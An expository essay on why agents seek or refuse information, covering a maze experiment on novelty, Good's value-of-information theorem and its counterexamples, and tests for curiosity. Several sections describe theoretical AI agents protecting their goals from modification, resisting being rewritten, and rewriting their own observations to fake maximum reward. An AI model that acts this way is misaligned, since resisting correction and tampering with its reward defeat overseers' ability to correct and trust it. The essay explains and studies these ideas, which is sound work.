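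Six pictures formed a path towards the goals. At each of them, one disk led a step forward and another led to one of two traps, from which participants had to return to the start of the path. At the fourth picture, the remaining disk led to a random picture in a region of 50 others. Within that region, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another random picture from the 50. To make sure that everyone entered the region at least once, the computer made the first disk each participant clicked at the fourth picture the one that led there.

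The last step on the path had only about a one in 100 million chance of leading to a different goal, so in practice each participant could reach only one. The researchers randomly assigned that goal a value of 2, 3 or 4 francs. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc and 17 the 4-franc. Those who found 2 francs had good reason to keep looking for something better, while those who found 4 francs knew that nothing better existed.

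After finding their goal for the first time, people spent less of their time in the random region if the goal was worth more. But some people with the 4-franc goal still explored the region, although they had no money to gain from it. People with the 2-franc goal searched for about as long on the last round as on the second. A program based on information gain would have explored the region less as it learned how the region worked.

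Asked afterwards to draw the connections between a selection of the pictures, 30 of the 57 participants correctly drew the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal, so the participants were not simply lost. More than a quarter also connected the fourth picture to a picture from the random region, and half of those people had never made that move. They seem to have understood that the disk could take them to pictures it had not yet taken them to.

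The researchers then compared four models of how people explore. Three added a reward for novelty, information gain or surprise, and the fourth rewarded only money. They fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. Novelty was by far the best explanation for most people, with information gain second, both overall and within each of the three groups. By the fifth round, the novelty model predicted more than 60% of people's clicks, compared with 33% for guessing. The model has about 30 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a summary of the behaviour that may not match what goes on in people's heads.

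The experiment probably understates how much some people explored without a financial reason. The researchers excluded four participants who took more than three times as many actions as the average for their group, treating this as a sign of inattention. Three of the four had found the 4-franc goal. They may well have been inattentive, but the same rule would have excluded very curious people.

An earlier experiment suggests why people might rely on novelty. Xu and colleagues had 12 people search for a goal in a smaller maze with no random region. Random clicking would have taken about 10,000 actions on average, but participants needed only 118. The pictures near the goal were the ones they had seen least, so looking for novelty led them towards it. If novelty usually leads people towards their goals, a built-in drive to seek it would be useful, though it would mislead them in a setting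 like the 50 pictures in random order.

This doesn't quite show that people are attracted to noise they know is noise. In the instructions, the researchers said only that they could not tell participants whether the maze involved chance, so someone with the 4-franc goal may have kept clicking to find out how the random region worked. She may also have enjoyed the pictures, which were more interesting than static. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the region to the endless stream of videos on social media. A more direct test would be to tell participants which disk led to random pictures, then count how often those with the 4-franc goal still clicked it.

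## Refusing knowledge that threatens a goal

An agent that turns away from static loses nothing, because it can't learn anything from static. It is more surprising when an agent refuses a fact that is true, possibly useful and effortless to learn. Such an agent may still want knowledge for its own sake, since even an agent that wanted only knowledge would refuse some of it.

### Why free information should not hurt

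In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a note proving that an agent that can look at more evidence before choosing, without losing anything by doing so, should expect to do at least as well as if it had chosen without looking. As Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse might have one chance of winning given who its jockey is, and another given everything known about the race. Ayer asked why we should bet by the second figure when each can be correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that we can expect to win more by using all the evidence.

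The proof takes three steps. As before, a₀ is the action the agent would choose without looking. For the geologist with even odds of oil, a₀ is drilling.

1. The expected value of a₀ is the average of what it would be worth after each possible result: E[U(a₀)] = Σₓ P(x) · E[U(a₀) | x].
2. Whatever result x the agent sees, it can still choose a₀. The best action after x is therefore at least as good as a₀: maxₐ E[U(a) | x] ≥ E[U(a₀) | x].
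3. Averaging over the results gives Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E[U(a) | x] ≥ E[U(a₀)].

The left side of the last line is what the agent expects to get if it looks first, and the right side is what it expects to get if it chooses now. The difference is the value of information, which therefore can't be negative and is zero only when nothing the agent could observe would change its choice. If the survey turns out to be useless, the geologist can ignore it and drill anyway.

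Several people had found much the same result before Good. Torsell describes a two-page note by Frank Ramsey that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in a Cambridge archive in 1986, a proof by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954, and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. One of Hosiasson's examples is a card lying face down. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3 in 13, until you notice a mark on the back and remember that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards.

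The theorem depends on some conditions:

- Looking costs nothing, counting time, effort and displeasure as costs.
- Looking does not change which actions are available or what they would achieve.
- The agent will revise its probabilities correctly, and will then choose the best action by the goal it has now.
- The agent has a definite probability for everything that matters, and ranks its options by expected utility.

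An agent that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake may have good reason to refuse free information when one of these conditions fails.

### When it pays not to know

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, imagines someone who prefers a crime novel to a biography because she likes suspense. If she first reads a plot summary that names the murderer, she will choose the biography and enjoy it less than she would have enjoyed the unspoiled novel. Whoever the murderer is, her pleasure depends on not knowing, so she is right to refuse the summary even if it is free. One could defend the theorem, which covers only free information, by saying that the lost suspense means the summary isn't free.

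Schwarz adapts this example from Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), which is mainly about imprecise beliefs, such as thinking that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60% without settling on one figure. Bradley and Steele show that Good's theorem does not hold on plausible theories of how people with such beliefs should choose.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that information can also do harm because of how other people react to it. Two farmers know that hail will destroy one of their crops, but not which. Each crop is worth 100, and both farmers dislike risk, so an amount m is worth √m to them. If they agree to share the surviving crop, each gets 50 for certain, which is worth about 7.1. But if the weather service publishes a perfect forecast before they sign, the lucky farmer will refuse to share. Before seeing the forecast, each farmer then has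 an even chance of 100 or nothing, which is worth ½ × √100 = 5, so both should hope that it is never published.

A farmer who saw the forecast in secret, with the other suspecting nothing, could sign when his own crop was doomed and refuse when it was safe. That would be worth about 8.5 to him. The public forecast hurts him because the other farmer sees it too.

Sometimes other people have already acted on a prediction of what you will do if you stay ignorant. In another of Schwarz's examples, a psychologist works out which of two boxes you would pick if you had no reason to prefer either, and puts a dollar in that box. If you just pick one, you can expect to get the dollar. Someone then offers you a note that names the box with the dollar, and you are 90% confident that the note is true. If you read it, you will follow it, and you will get only 90 cents on average. Schwarz's verdict assumes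 causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would bring about.

People may also stay ignorant because they don't trust their future selves to be disciplined, a choice the economists Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti analysed in 2000. For example, a woman who has given up smoking would get pleasure worth 5 from going back to it, but the harm to her health would be either 8 or 16, with even odds. Today she counts the harm in full, so she does not want to smoke in either case. But she knows that tomorrow, with a cigarette in front of her, she will count future harm at only half its size.

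- If she does not know how harmful smoking is, she will weigh half the average harm, which is 6, against a pleasure of 5. She will refuse the cigarette.
- If she has learned that the harm is 16, she will weigh 8 against 5 and refuse, as she would have done anyway.
- If she has learned that it is only 8, she will weigh 4 against 5 and smoke. By today's reckoning, that leaves her 3 worse off.

Accurate, free information therefore costs her ½ × 3 = 1.5 on average.

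Good's theorem still holds for people with an ordinary dislike of risk, like the farmers, because expected utility already allows for it. In 2010 the philosopher Lara Buchak considered agents that also give extra weight to the worse outcomes. Say the geologist can sell her rights to the field for 80, or keep them and receive 100 if there is oil and nothing if there isn't. When she values a gamble, she squares her chance of getting at least each possible amount. Without a survey, keeping the field is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25 to her, so she will sell for 80.

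Someone now offers her a free survey that is right 90% of the time. After a favourable report, keeping the field would be worth 0.9² × 100 = 81, so she would keep it. After an unfavourable one, she would sell. Before she sees the report, she has a 95% chance of getting at least 80 and a 45% chance of getting another 20. By her own method, that is worth 0.95² × 80 + 0.45² × 20 = 76.25, which is less than the 80 she can get by selling now, so she should turn the survey down.

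An agent that went by the average would expect 85 with the survey and gladly accept it. Philosophers disagree about whether the geologist's refusal is reasonable or shows a flaw in her attitude to risk. Either way, she refuses because of what she would do with the knowledge, not because she dislikes it or is indifferent to it.

### Knowledge that might replace the goal

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent will want the same things after it looks at the evidence. Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions, which represent what they want, from modification. He calls this a drive, but a system would protect its goal because doing so served the goal, not because it had a built-in drive like human curiosity. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for this reason. He points out that filing a tax return helps people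 achieve many of their aims, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom's own argument for goal preservation is that a machine that wants paperclips can expect there to be more of them in future if it still wants them then. A change of goal is therefore a loss by the standard of the goal it has now. Its later self might be content with a new goal, but the machine that decides today has no reason to care about that. The argument covers only final goals, so the machine should readily give up a plan to build a steelworks if it learns of a cheaper source of wire.

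Bostrom thinks that goal preservation is in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can make exact copies of itself doesn't need any particular copy to keep running, as long as something keeps pursuing its goal. But he and Omohundro both allow exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others can see it has that goal and will trust it. It might have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might save memory by deleting a part of its goal that takes up a lot of space and hardly ever makes a difference.

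Bostrom gives several reasons why knowledge may not be worth having, besides the resources learning takes and the availability of expert advice, which were mentioned earlier. Knowledge may take up storage, an agent may have a final goal of not knowing certain things, and ignorance may help it make commitments or satisfy other people's wishes. He doesn't list the danger that knowledge will change the agent's final goals, but this reason follows from his argument for goal preservation. If an agent has reason to prevent changes to its final goals, it has reason not to learn things that would cause such changes, unless the knowledge is useful enough to be worth the risk.

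This danger never arises in standard decision theory, where evidence changes an agent's probabilities but not its goal. In real agents, learning may change both. Someone who spends a year among monks to study their economy may come home wanting to be a monk. A program may learn by adjusting the same network that determines what it pursues. Bostrom also notes that an agent that revises its basic picture of the world may have to translate its goal into new terms, and it can make mistakes in doing so.

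We can calculate how much risk an agent should accept. An agent expects to achieve 100 by its goal. Some piece of knowledge would raise this to 110, but there is a probability p that learning it would replace the goal, and then the agent would achieve nothing that it now cares about. A purely instrumental agent should accept if

110 · (1 − p) > 100

which means that p must be below 1/11, or about 9%.

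A second agent has the same goal but also values having this knowledge at 20, whatever it goes on to want. It should accept if

110 · (1 − p) + 20 > 100

which allows p to be as high as 3/11, or about 27%. At any risk between 9% and 27%, the second agent accepts and the first refuses. If the second agent valued the knowledge only on condition that its goal survived, its limit would be about 23%.

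The gap depends on how useful the knowledge is:

| What the goal is worth if the agent learns and keeps its goal | Highest risk for an instrumental agent | Highest risk for an agent that also values the knowledge at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the knowledge is useless) | 0% | 20% |
| 110 | 9% | 27% |
| 150 | 33% | 47% |

As with the price of the geologist's survey, an onlooker who does not know what the agent expects can misread the result. An instrumental agent that thought the knowledge would raise its achievement to 137.5 would also accept a risk of up to 27%. So would one that underestimated the danger to its goal. The top row is the clearest case. An instrumental agent should refuse knowledge it knows to be useless if it also knows that learning it might make it lose its goal, however small the risk.

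Bostrom's remark about expert advice suggests another way to separate the two agents. If a trusted adviser learns the dangerous fact and tells the agent only what to do, the agent achieves 110 with no risk to its goal. The instrumental agent then gains nothing by learning the fact itself, and should refuse if there is any risk. The agent that values the knowledge at 20 would still accept a risk of up to 18%, because the advice lets it benefit from the fact but doesn't give it the knowledge. This works only if the agent trusts the adviser, since an instrumental agent that didn't would have a reason to check the fact for itself.

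### What a pure knowledge seeker turns down

An agent that wants only knowledge also has a goal to protect. KL-KSA, the ideal agent that values only information gain, tries to learn as much as possible over its whole future. Orseau and colleagues show that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. If a trap contains nothing worth learning, entering it would end the agent's inquiry.

For instance, a knowledge seeker expects to learn 100 bits if it carries on as before. It can learn another 10 bits only by entering a locked room, where there is a probability p that the door will shut behind it for good. Going in yields an expected 10 + 100 · (1 − p) bits and staying out yields 100, so the agent should go in only if p is below 10%. The instrumental agent's limit is almost the same, at 9%. Both would refuse at 12%, so an onlooker couldn't tell from that refusal which one valued knowledge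 for its own sake.

He may learn more from the order in which they act. If the room will stay open, the knowledge seeker should enter it last, after learning the other 100 bits, when it has nothing to lose. An agent that wants the room's contents for making paperclips has a reason to go in early or not at all, because the knowledge is little use once the paperclips are made.

How an agent treats unknown dangers depends on more than whether it seeks knowledge. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) study reinforcement learners, which are designed to maximize reward. Suppose such a program is guaranteed to eventually do about as well as the best possible policy in any computable environment. Cohen and Hutter prove that, under an assumption about the true environment, the program is certain to be destroyed or incapacitated. An action it has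 never tried might be the best one, so it has to keep trying things, and eventually it tries something fatal.

These programs are built only to maximize reward, yet they explore until they destroy themselves, whereas KL-KSA is built only to gain knowledge and stays out of traps. The difference comes partly from the guarantee. KL-KSA weighs what it might learn from an action against what it might lose, and it can learn to predict the results of actions it never takes, such as falling into a pit.

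Some agents would go beyond avoiding dangerous facts and shut out the world altogether. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau compare four ideal agents with access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it.

- A reinforcement learner sets the box to report the maximum reward for ever. If it otherwise expects half the maximum, it will do this by the time it is two-thirds sure that there is such a box.
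- An agent with a goal defined by its observations sets the box to show that it has achieved the goal.
- An agent that wants to make correct predictions sets the box to show something easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent, an earlier relative of KL-KSA, does not keep using the box, because it can learn nothing from a picture that it made itself.

The second and third agents must replace their view of the world with an invented one, so they refuse all further knowledge. The reinforcement learner can fake only the reward and leave the rest of what it sees unchanged. Of the four, only the knowledge seeker has a steady interest in what the outside world is really like.

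Ring and Orseau then let the world rewrite the agents' programs, so the agents can in effect die. Under some simplifying conditions, the reinforcement learner now behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. The prediction seeker has more difficulty, because it must learn about the world to stay safe, but while learning it makes the wrong predictions it is designed to avoid. The knowledge seeker also has to stop the world from rewriting it, since it can't keep choosing what to investigate once its program has been changed. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it somewhat more timid. They argue for most of this informally rather than proving it.

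So we should expect nearly every kind of agent to be cautious about danger, including agents that love knowledge. We learn more from what an agent thinks is dangerous. A sealed factory might have everything needed to make paperclips forever but nothing new to discover. A paperclip-maker should move in, and KL-KSA should stay away. A library might hold endless discoveries but no wire for paperclips. KL-KSA should move in even if it could never make a paperclip again, while the paperclip-maker should stay only as long as it is learning something useful for making them.

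### People who would rather not know

People often refuse free information. Pierson and Goodman (2014), in *Uncertainty and Denial*, mention that many people do not want to learn that someone else got a better deal on something expensive they have just bought, or to learn the sex of their child before it is born. Neither refusal seems to defend a final goal, since the buyer wants to avoid feeling foolish and the parents, like the reader with the crime novel, want to keep a surprise.

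Pierson and Goodman propose another motive, saving effort. In their model, people want to know whether something will happen so they can decide how much to plan for it. A person can find out and plan only if necessary, plan based on the odds, or put the matter out of mind. Pierson and Goodman call the last option living in denial, and assume it has some value because it frees attention for other things.

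In a simplified version, a loss has probability q. Planning for it takes effort worth 4 and saves 10 if the loss occurs, for a net gain of 6 in that case. Putting the matter out of her mind is worth 1.

- If she finds out, she plans only when the loss is coming, and expects 6q, less any price she pays for the information.
- If she plans without finding out, she expects 10q − 4.
- If she ignores the matter, she gets 1.

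If the information is free, she should want it when q is above 1/6 and otherwise prefer not to know. If it costs 1, she should buy it only when q is between 1/3 and 3/4. She does better to forget about the loss when q is below that range, and to assume the worst and start planning when q is above it.

To test predictions of this kind, Pierson and Goodman asked 300 people online to imagine being locked in a room for an hour, with some chance of gaining or losing between 10 and 10,000 dollars when they left. On average, people wanted to be told the outcome at the start. Their desire to know was stronger when the event was more likely, when more money was at stake, and when the news concerned a loss rather than a gain. In a second experiment, participants imagined paying up to 2,000 dollars to learn about a gain or loss of 1,000 dollars. When the information had a price, interest was highest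 at intermediate odds, as the model predicts, although the effect was small.

The answers were hypothetical, so nobody in the study had to pay. Still, these people avoided news of gains more than news of losses, which is the opposite of what we might expect if people mainly used ignorance to protect their feelings. Pierson and Goodman add that someone may say she wants to know because she is nervous, when nervousness is just how her brain gets her to seek information that is usually good for planning. On this view, the nervousness is real, but it exists because it was useful, like a built-in drive.

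Refusals of medical tests are harder to interpret because the results can affect both feelings and plans. Huntington's is a fatal inherited brain disease, and a genetic test can tell people at risk whether they carry the gene. The result could affect whether they marry, have children or save for old age. By Good's theorem, someone who cared only about making those decisions well should want a free test. A person might decline for any of the reasons described above, and we can't identify which from the refusal alone. She might fear how an insurer would react, doubt that she would finish her degree if the news were bad, or not want to spend twenty years thinking about the result.

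We could ask her whether she would take the test if she knew the result wouldn't upset her. She should say yes if she is protecting her feelings, but still say no if she is afraid of what she would do or come to want. A devout man who won't read a sceptical book may have the second motive, refusing because he expects that he would be quite happy as an unbeliever.

Some people prefer not to know about harm to others. A shopper, for example, may not want to hear how a cheap shirt was made. If he only wants to avoid guilt, he should be willing to learn as long as he won't feel bad. But perhaps he knows that he would then buy a more expensive shirt, and he wants to keep his money. In that case he is protecting his aim of saving money from his concern for others, which the knowledge would strengthen.

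People can even refuse knowledge for the sake of knowledge. Researchers testing a drug often arrange not to know which patients have received it, because knowing might bias how they judge the patients' progress. They give up one fact for a while to learn a more important one, as a knowledge seeker should when it has reason to doubt its own judgement.

### People who look and regret it

Ignorance can often protect people's feelings, yet they often give up that protection. *The seductive lure of curiosity*, the review by FitzGibbon and colleagues, describes a 2016 experiment by Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan that used joke pens, some of which gave a small electric shock when clicked. People were more likely to click the pens when they knew only that some gave shocks than when they knew which ones did. Hsee and Ruan found the same pattern with the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard and with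 unpleasant pictures of insects.

Information gain fits this result well. You learn nothing by clicking a pen that you already know is harmless or already know gives a shock. If half the pens give shocks, clicking an unlabelled one gives you one bit of information. People didn't need that information, except perhaps to decide which pens to avoid, and it would have been easier to avoid them all. But people who are kept waiting may also click pens because they are bored, and an unlabelled pen is more exciting than a labelled one. As with the agent that keeps tossing a fair coin, we can't easily separate wanting the result from wanting the excitement.

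The review includes less physical examples. In one study, people chose which of two small pictures to enlarge. They picked negative pictures, such as open wounds and scenes of war, at least 30% of the time, even when the alternative was neutral or pleasant. In another, people chose to listen in on conversations about themselves even though they expected to hear insults. People were more eager to seek unpleasant information when they could get it immediately rather than later, and when it was for themselves rather than someone else.

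FitzGibbon and colleagues suggest that curiosity can work like a craving. Addiction researchers distinguish wanting something (feeling a strong pull towards it) from liking it once you have it. An addict may want a drug intensely but no longer enjoy it. Someone may also feel a pull towards an answer she doesn't expect to enjoy, particularly if she can have it immediately. In support, FitzGibbon and colleagues cite brain scans of people deciding whether to risk a shock to get food or to learn the secret of a magic trick. Some of the same reward areas were active when people accepted the risk for either one. But cravings for food grow with hunger, and they admit that it isn't clear what corresponds to hunger in curiosity.

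If they are right, such people are not looking in order to feel better, and they usually have no practical use for what they find. Their curiosity is then terminal, meaning that it serves no further end, but they may not endorse it on reflection. Someone who listens at a door, hears an insult and wishes she hadn't may well decide to stay away next time, refusing knowledge that she still wants.

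## What choices can and cannot reveal about motives

A person can want to hear what others say about her and still decide not to listen at the door, so an onlooker who saw only that decision would misjudge her curiosity. He could judge her motives better by watching her in several situations, because motives that lead to the same choice in one situation often lead to different choices in another.

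The table below predicts what four simple agents would do in the four tests. Each has only one reason to seek information, judges evidence correctly and always takes its best option. The goal-seeker wants something other than knowledge, such as money or paperclips, and plans far ahead. The information seeker values information gain about how the world works, as KL-KSA does. The surprise seeker values observations it thought unlikely. The worrier cares how some things turn out and dislikes the suspense.

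| Agent | A fact that can't affect its decisions | How long it searches as the stake rises | Noise it knows is noise | Knowledge that threatens its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeker | Pays nothing | Longer, but not at all if nothing is at stake | Ignores it | Refuses, unless the knowledge is useful enough |
| Information seeker | Pays | The same, whatever the stake | Ignores it | Refuses, unless it expects to learn more overall |
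| Surprise seeker | Pays, if it can't predict the answer | Never stops, whatever the stake | Keeps watching | Refuses, unless it expects more surprise overall |
| Worrier | Pays only to end her suspense | Longer, but not at all if nothing is at stake | Ignores it, unless she has bet on it | May accept, if it would stop her caring |

The goal-seeker pays nothing only if it expects never to use the fact, even long after the experiment.

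The surprise seeker never stops drawing balls from the urn because their colors never become fully predictable. Even when the seeker is certain that 70% of the balls are red, each draw gives it an average of 0.88 bits of surprise. It values surprise at 5 per bit, so each draw is worth 4.4 to it and costs only 0.3.

The worrier finds uncertainty harder to bear when more depends on it, so she searches longer as the stake rises and looks just like the goal-seeker in the urn game. To tell them apart, an experimenter could make each player commit to a guess and then offer more balls before announcing the result. The goal-seeker would buy none, while the worrier would still buy some, and more when the prize was bigger. People in the pain study behaved rather like the worrier, since they accepted pain more often when the prizes were larger.

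In the last column, the information seeker and the surprise seeker can differ on whether to learn the same fact. Suppose a screen shows pictures that follow a secret code, which neither agent could ever crack by watching. Each picture carries 3 bits of surprise, and the key to the code carries 100. The information seeker should read the key, because it would learn 100 bits about how the screen works. The surprise seeker should refuse to read the key if it expects to watch more than 33 pictures, because they would no longer surprise it once it knew the code.

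The worrier may welcome a fact that changes what she wants. She has already placed her bet and can do nothing more to win, and her suspense would end if she stopped caring about the prize. Most people would hesitate, because they want the prize as well as peace of mind. They also have several motives at once, so they will rarely fit one row exactly.

### A reward for learning that changes no choice

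Tests of this kind cannot expose every motive, however many we run, because an agent can receive a reward for learning and still choose exactly as it would without one.

The proof comes from work on *reward shaping*, in which programmers give a learning program extra rewards to guide it towards a distant goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the programmer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 points overall and a move back loses 1. The bicycle therefore gains 1 point each time it moves forward and back, and it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. In 1998, two researchers saw something similar when their simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point.

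The remedy is to charge the bicycle 3 for each move away from the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general version of this. Give every state s of the world a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which works like height on a hill. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add the reward

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that comes one step later counts for γ times as much. As long as the potentials stay within fixed limits, the extra rewards over an endless life add up to

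[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains depends only on where the agent started, so the extra reward can't make one course of action better than another. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from simple rescaling, any other change to the rewards can alter the best choice in some environment.

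Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extended the theorem to potentials that depend on everything the agent has seen so far, and therefore on what it knows. That lets us set the potential to minus the agent's uncertainty H. At 5 per bit, the reward for each day is then

F = 5 · (H before − γ · H after)

The agent gets the same discounted total from this reward whether or not it learns, even though the reward on any given day is larger when its uncertainty falls further. Suppose γ is 0.9 per day and the agent doesn't know whether the deep layer of rock is red or grey, which is one bit of uncertainty. If it finds out today, it gets 5 today and nothing afterwards. If it never finds out, it gets 5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 every day for ever, which is also worth 5 today. The table compares this with a plain reward of 5 for each bit of information gain.

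| When the agent learns the colour | Total value today of the plain reward | Total value today of the reward based on a potential |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | 5 |
| In two days | 4.05 | 5 |
| Never | 0 | 5 |

An agent with the potential-based reward will pay nothing for the colour. If it also wants money, it will pay exactly what the first geologist would for surveys. As long as it lives forever and chooses optimally, no experiment on its choices could detect the reward.

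It is doubtful whether we should call this agent curious. Over its whole life, the reward adds 5 to the value of every possible course of action, so the agent ranks them just as it would without the reward. We therefore have little reason to say it wants knowledge for its own sake. But a researcher who could record the reward inside the agent would see it jump from 0.5 to 5 on the day the agent learned the colour. So a burst of reward at good moments for learning, like the activity in the monkeys' dopamine neurons, does not by itself show that an animal would give anything up to learn.

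The theorem concerns optimal choices, but real programs have to learn which choices are optimal. Lidayan and colleagues gave one program 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. When they added a potential equal to the number of different levers the program had tried, it tried more of them and still settled on the right one. An observer could have seen that difference but might not have known what caused it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for several learning methods, a program with the kind of reward Ng and colleagues described learns the same way as one that started with different estimates of how good each action was. Under a broad range of conditions, nobody could tell the two programs apart by their behaviour.

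### When a reward for information does show

Designers who want a program to seek information usually give it something closer to the plain reward. *VIME* (2016), for example, gives its program an intrinsic reward for the information gained at each step. As the table shows, an agent that discounts the future would give up something to get this reward sooner, and would give up more if it would otherwise never get the reward.

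For an agent that does not discount the future, γ is 1. Lidayan and colleagues point out that the plain reward then has the form of a potential-based one. Over a life of T steps, it adds up to

H₀ − H_T

which is the agent's uncertainty at the start minus its uncertainty at the end. Such an agent does not care when it learns something, only whether it ever does. It would pay nothing to hear a lottery result a few seconds early, but it would pay for the colour of a layer of rock that it would otherwise never see.

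Since H_T can't be negative, the total can't be more than H₀, whereas total surprise has no such limit. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) also describes expected learning as the number of bits an agent needed to identify its environment minus the number it still needs. An agent that values knowledge at 5 per bit and has 100 bits left to learn can gain at most 500 by learning. If one option is better by 10,000 for its other goals, it will choose that option despite its curiosity. An onlooker who saw only its biggest decisions would miss that curiosity.

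The limit also disappears if the agent's initial uncertainty is infinite. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Writing down the bias exactly could take infinitely many digits, so the agent always has more to learn. The total it learns grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses, by about half a bit each time the number doubles. An agent that lost some reward with every toss would still stop eventually.

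Sun and colleagues measure learning by how far each observation moves the agent's beliefs, and they point out that gains measured this way add up only on average. If the evidence points one way and then the other, the agent's beliefs move twice but may end up where they started. A program rewarded for each movement could collect rewards for a while without knowing any more than before.

A program rewarded for gaining information has less reason to explore as it learns. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, this reward shrinks to zero as the program comes to understand its environment. The program then values its options as if it cared only about its task. Tests for this kind of curiosity should therefore put the program somewhere unfamiliar.

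### Changing the situation

Experimenters can often learn more by changing the situation than by watching for longer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) discusses earlier findings that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces uncertainty about an agent's rewards. Four changes are especially useful for studying curiosity.

One way to test whether curiosity serves a goal is to remove the information's use. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) describes a simulated rat in a maze that had no preference about where it was. When its goals included finding out what each place was like, it explored the maze thoroughly and avoided places it had already visited. Without that goal, it had no reason to move again after its first step, because it could tell it was somewhere safe.

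Changing the price can show how much an agent wants to know something. This works best with a useless fact, because the most the agent will pay is then the value it puts on the knowledge alone. The experimenter can also vary how much there is to learn. An information seeker that values one bit of information at 5 should pay 5 to learn the colour of a layer that is equally likely to be red or grey. It should pay 10 if there are four equally likely colours, but only about 2.3 if there are two and it is already 90% sure that the layer is grey. A worrier should pay nothing in any of these cases if nothing it cares about depends on the colour.

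Shortening an agent's horizon, the time over which it can use what it learns, removes later uses of that knowledge. Suppose a fact will save an agent 1 unit on each day it has left. A goal-seeker should give up at most 10 units for the fact with ten days left, 1 on the last day, and nothing after its last decision. An agent that also valued the knowledge for its own sake at 5 units should give up at most 15, 6 and 5. The experiment in which people got a single balloon used the same idea.

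When an agent's life is short, its choices can reveal even a reward based on a potential. Lidayan and colleagues show that the potentials no longer cancel completely when the agent looks only a limited number of steps ahead. With ten days left, the agent in the earlier example would collect 3.26 by staying ignorant and 5 by looking today, so it would give up as much as 1.74 in reward to see the colour. With fifty days left, it would give up less than 0.03.

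The relevant time horizon is how far ahead the agent thinks the information could be useful. A dying man may want to learn something that will help his grandchildren, and a program about to shut down may expect a copy of itself to continue its work.

For the same reason, telling an agent that a fact is useless helps only if the agent believes it. The experimenter can ask the agent what it would do after each possible answer. A stricter check is to offer it a small payment to commit to one action before learning the answer. The geologist who wrongly thinks that the colour of the rock predicts oil would expect to lose 22 by promising to drill whatever the colour, so she should turn down a payment of 1. The second geologist, who knows that the colour has nothing to do with the oil, would take the 1, promise to drill, and then pay 3 to learn the colour. Her promise rules out any use for the colour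 in this field, though she might still hope to use it in another.

### Habits that outlive their purpose

Someone may also look things up out of habit, even though she no longer has a use for the information or much interest in it. Psychologists who study animals separate habits from goal-directed acts with a procedure called *outcome devaluation*. A typical experiment has three stages:

1. The researchers teach a hungry rat to press a lever for sugar pellets.
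2. Away from the lever, they let it eat some pellets and then make it feel ill, until it no longer wants them.
3. They put it back with the lever but give it no pellets, so that it can't learn anything new about what pressing brings.

A rat that was pressing because it wanted pellets should now press less, while one that was pressing out of habit should keep pressing as before. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported in 1981 that rats pressed less after this treatment, and Adams later found that rats with much longer training did not.

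We can test information seeking in a similar way, but we need to devalue both the use of the information and the information itself. Suppose a woman looks up a company's share price every morning. One day she sells all her shares in the company. On another day, she hears the price on the radio before looking it up.

| Why she looks up the price | After she sells her shares | After she hears the price on the radio |
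|---|---|---|
| To decide whether to sell | Stops | Doesn't look |
| Because she wants to know it | Carries on | Doesn't look |
| Out of habit | Carries on | Looks anyway |

If she carries on after selling her shares, she may be curious or may only have a habit. The radio helps to tell these apart, because a curious person who already has the answer doesn't need to look for it. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) counts stopping once satisfied as one of the main features of *specific curiosity*, the desire for a particular piece of information. In the paper's example, a reader who has just finished a gripping book goes straight back to the shop for a different one, because she already knows how the first one ends.

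The woman might have other reasons for looking. She may be thinking of buying the shares back, or may not trust the radio. An experimenter would have to check for these, just as he would have to check that a participant believed a fact was useless.

### Where the desire came from

Suppose an agent passes all of these tests. It gives something up to learn facts it knows it will never use, loses interest once it has the answer, and ignores random noise. We could reasonably conclude that it wants knowledge for its own sake, but we still would not know why it does.

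Orseau built the desire for knowledge into his agent from the start. Another agent might start out wanting only paperclips and come to want knowledge for its own sake as it grew more intelligent. If the two agents now have the same goals, beliefs and abilities, they will make the same choices in every experiment, because an agent chooses according to what it wants and believes now.

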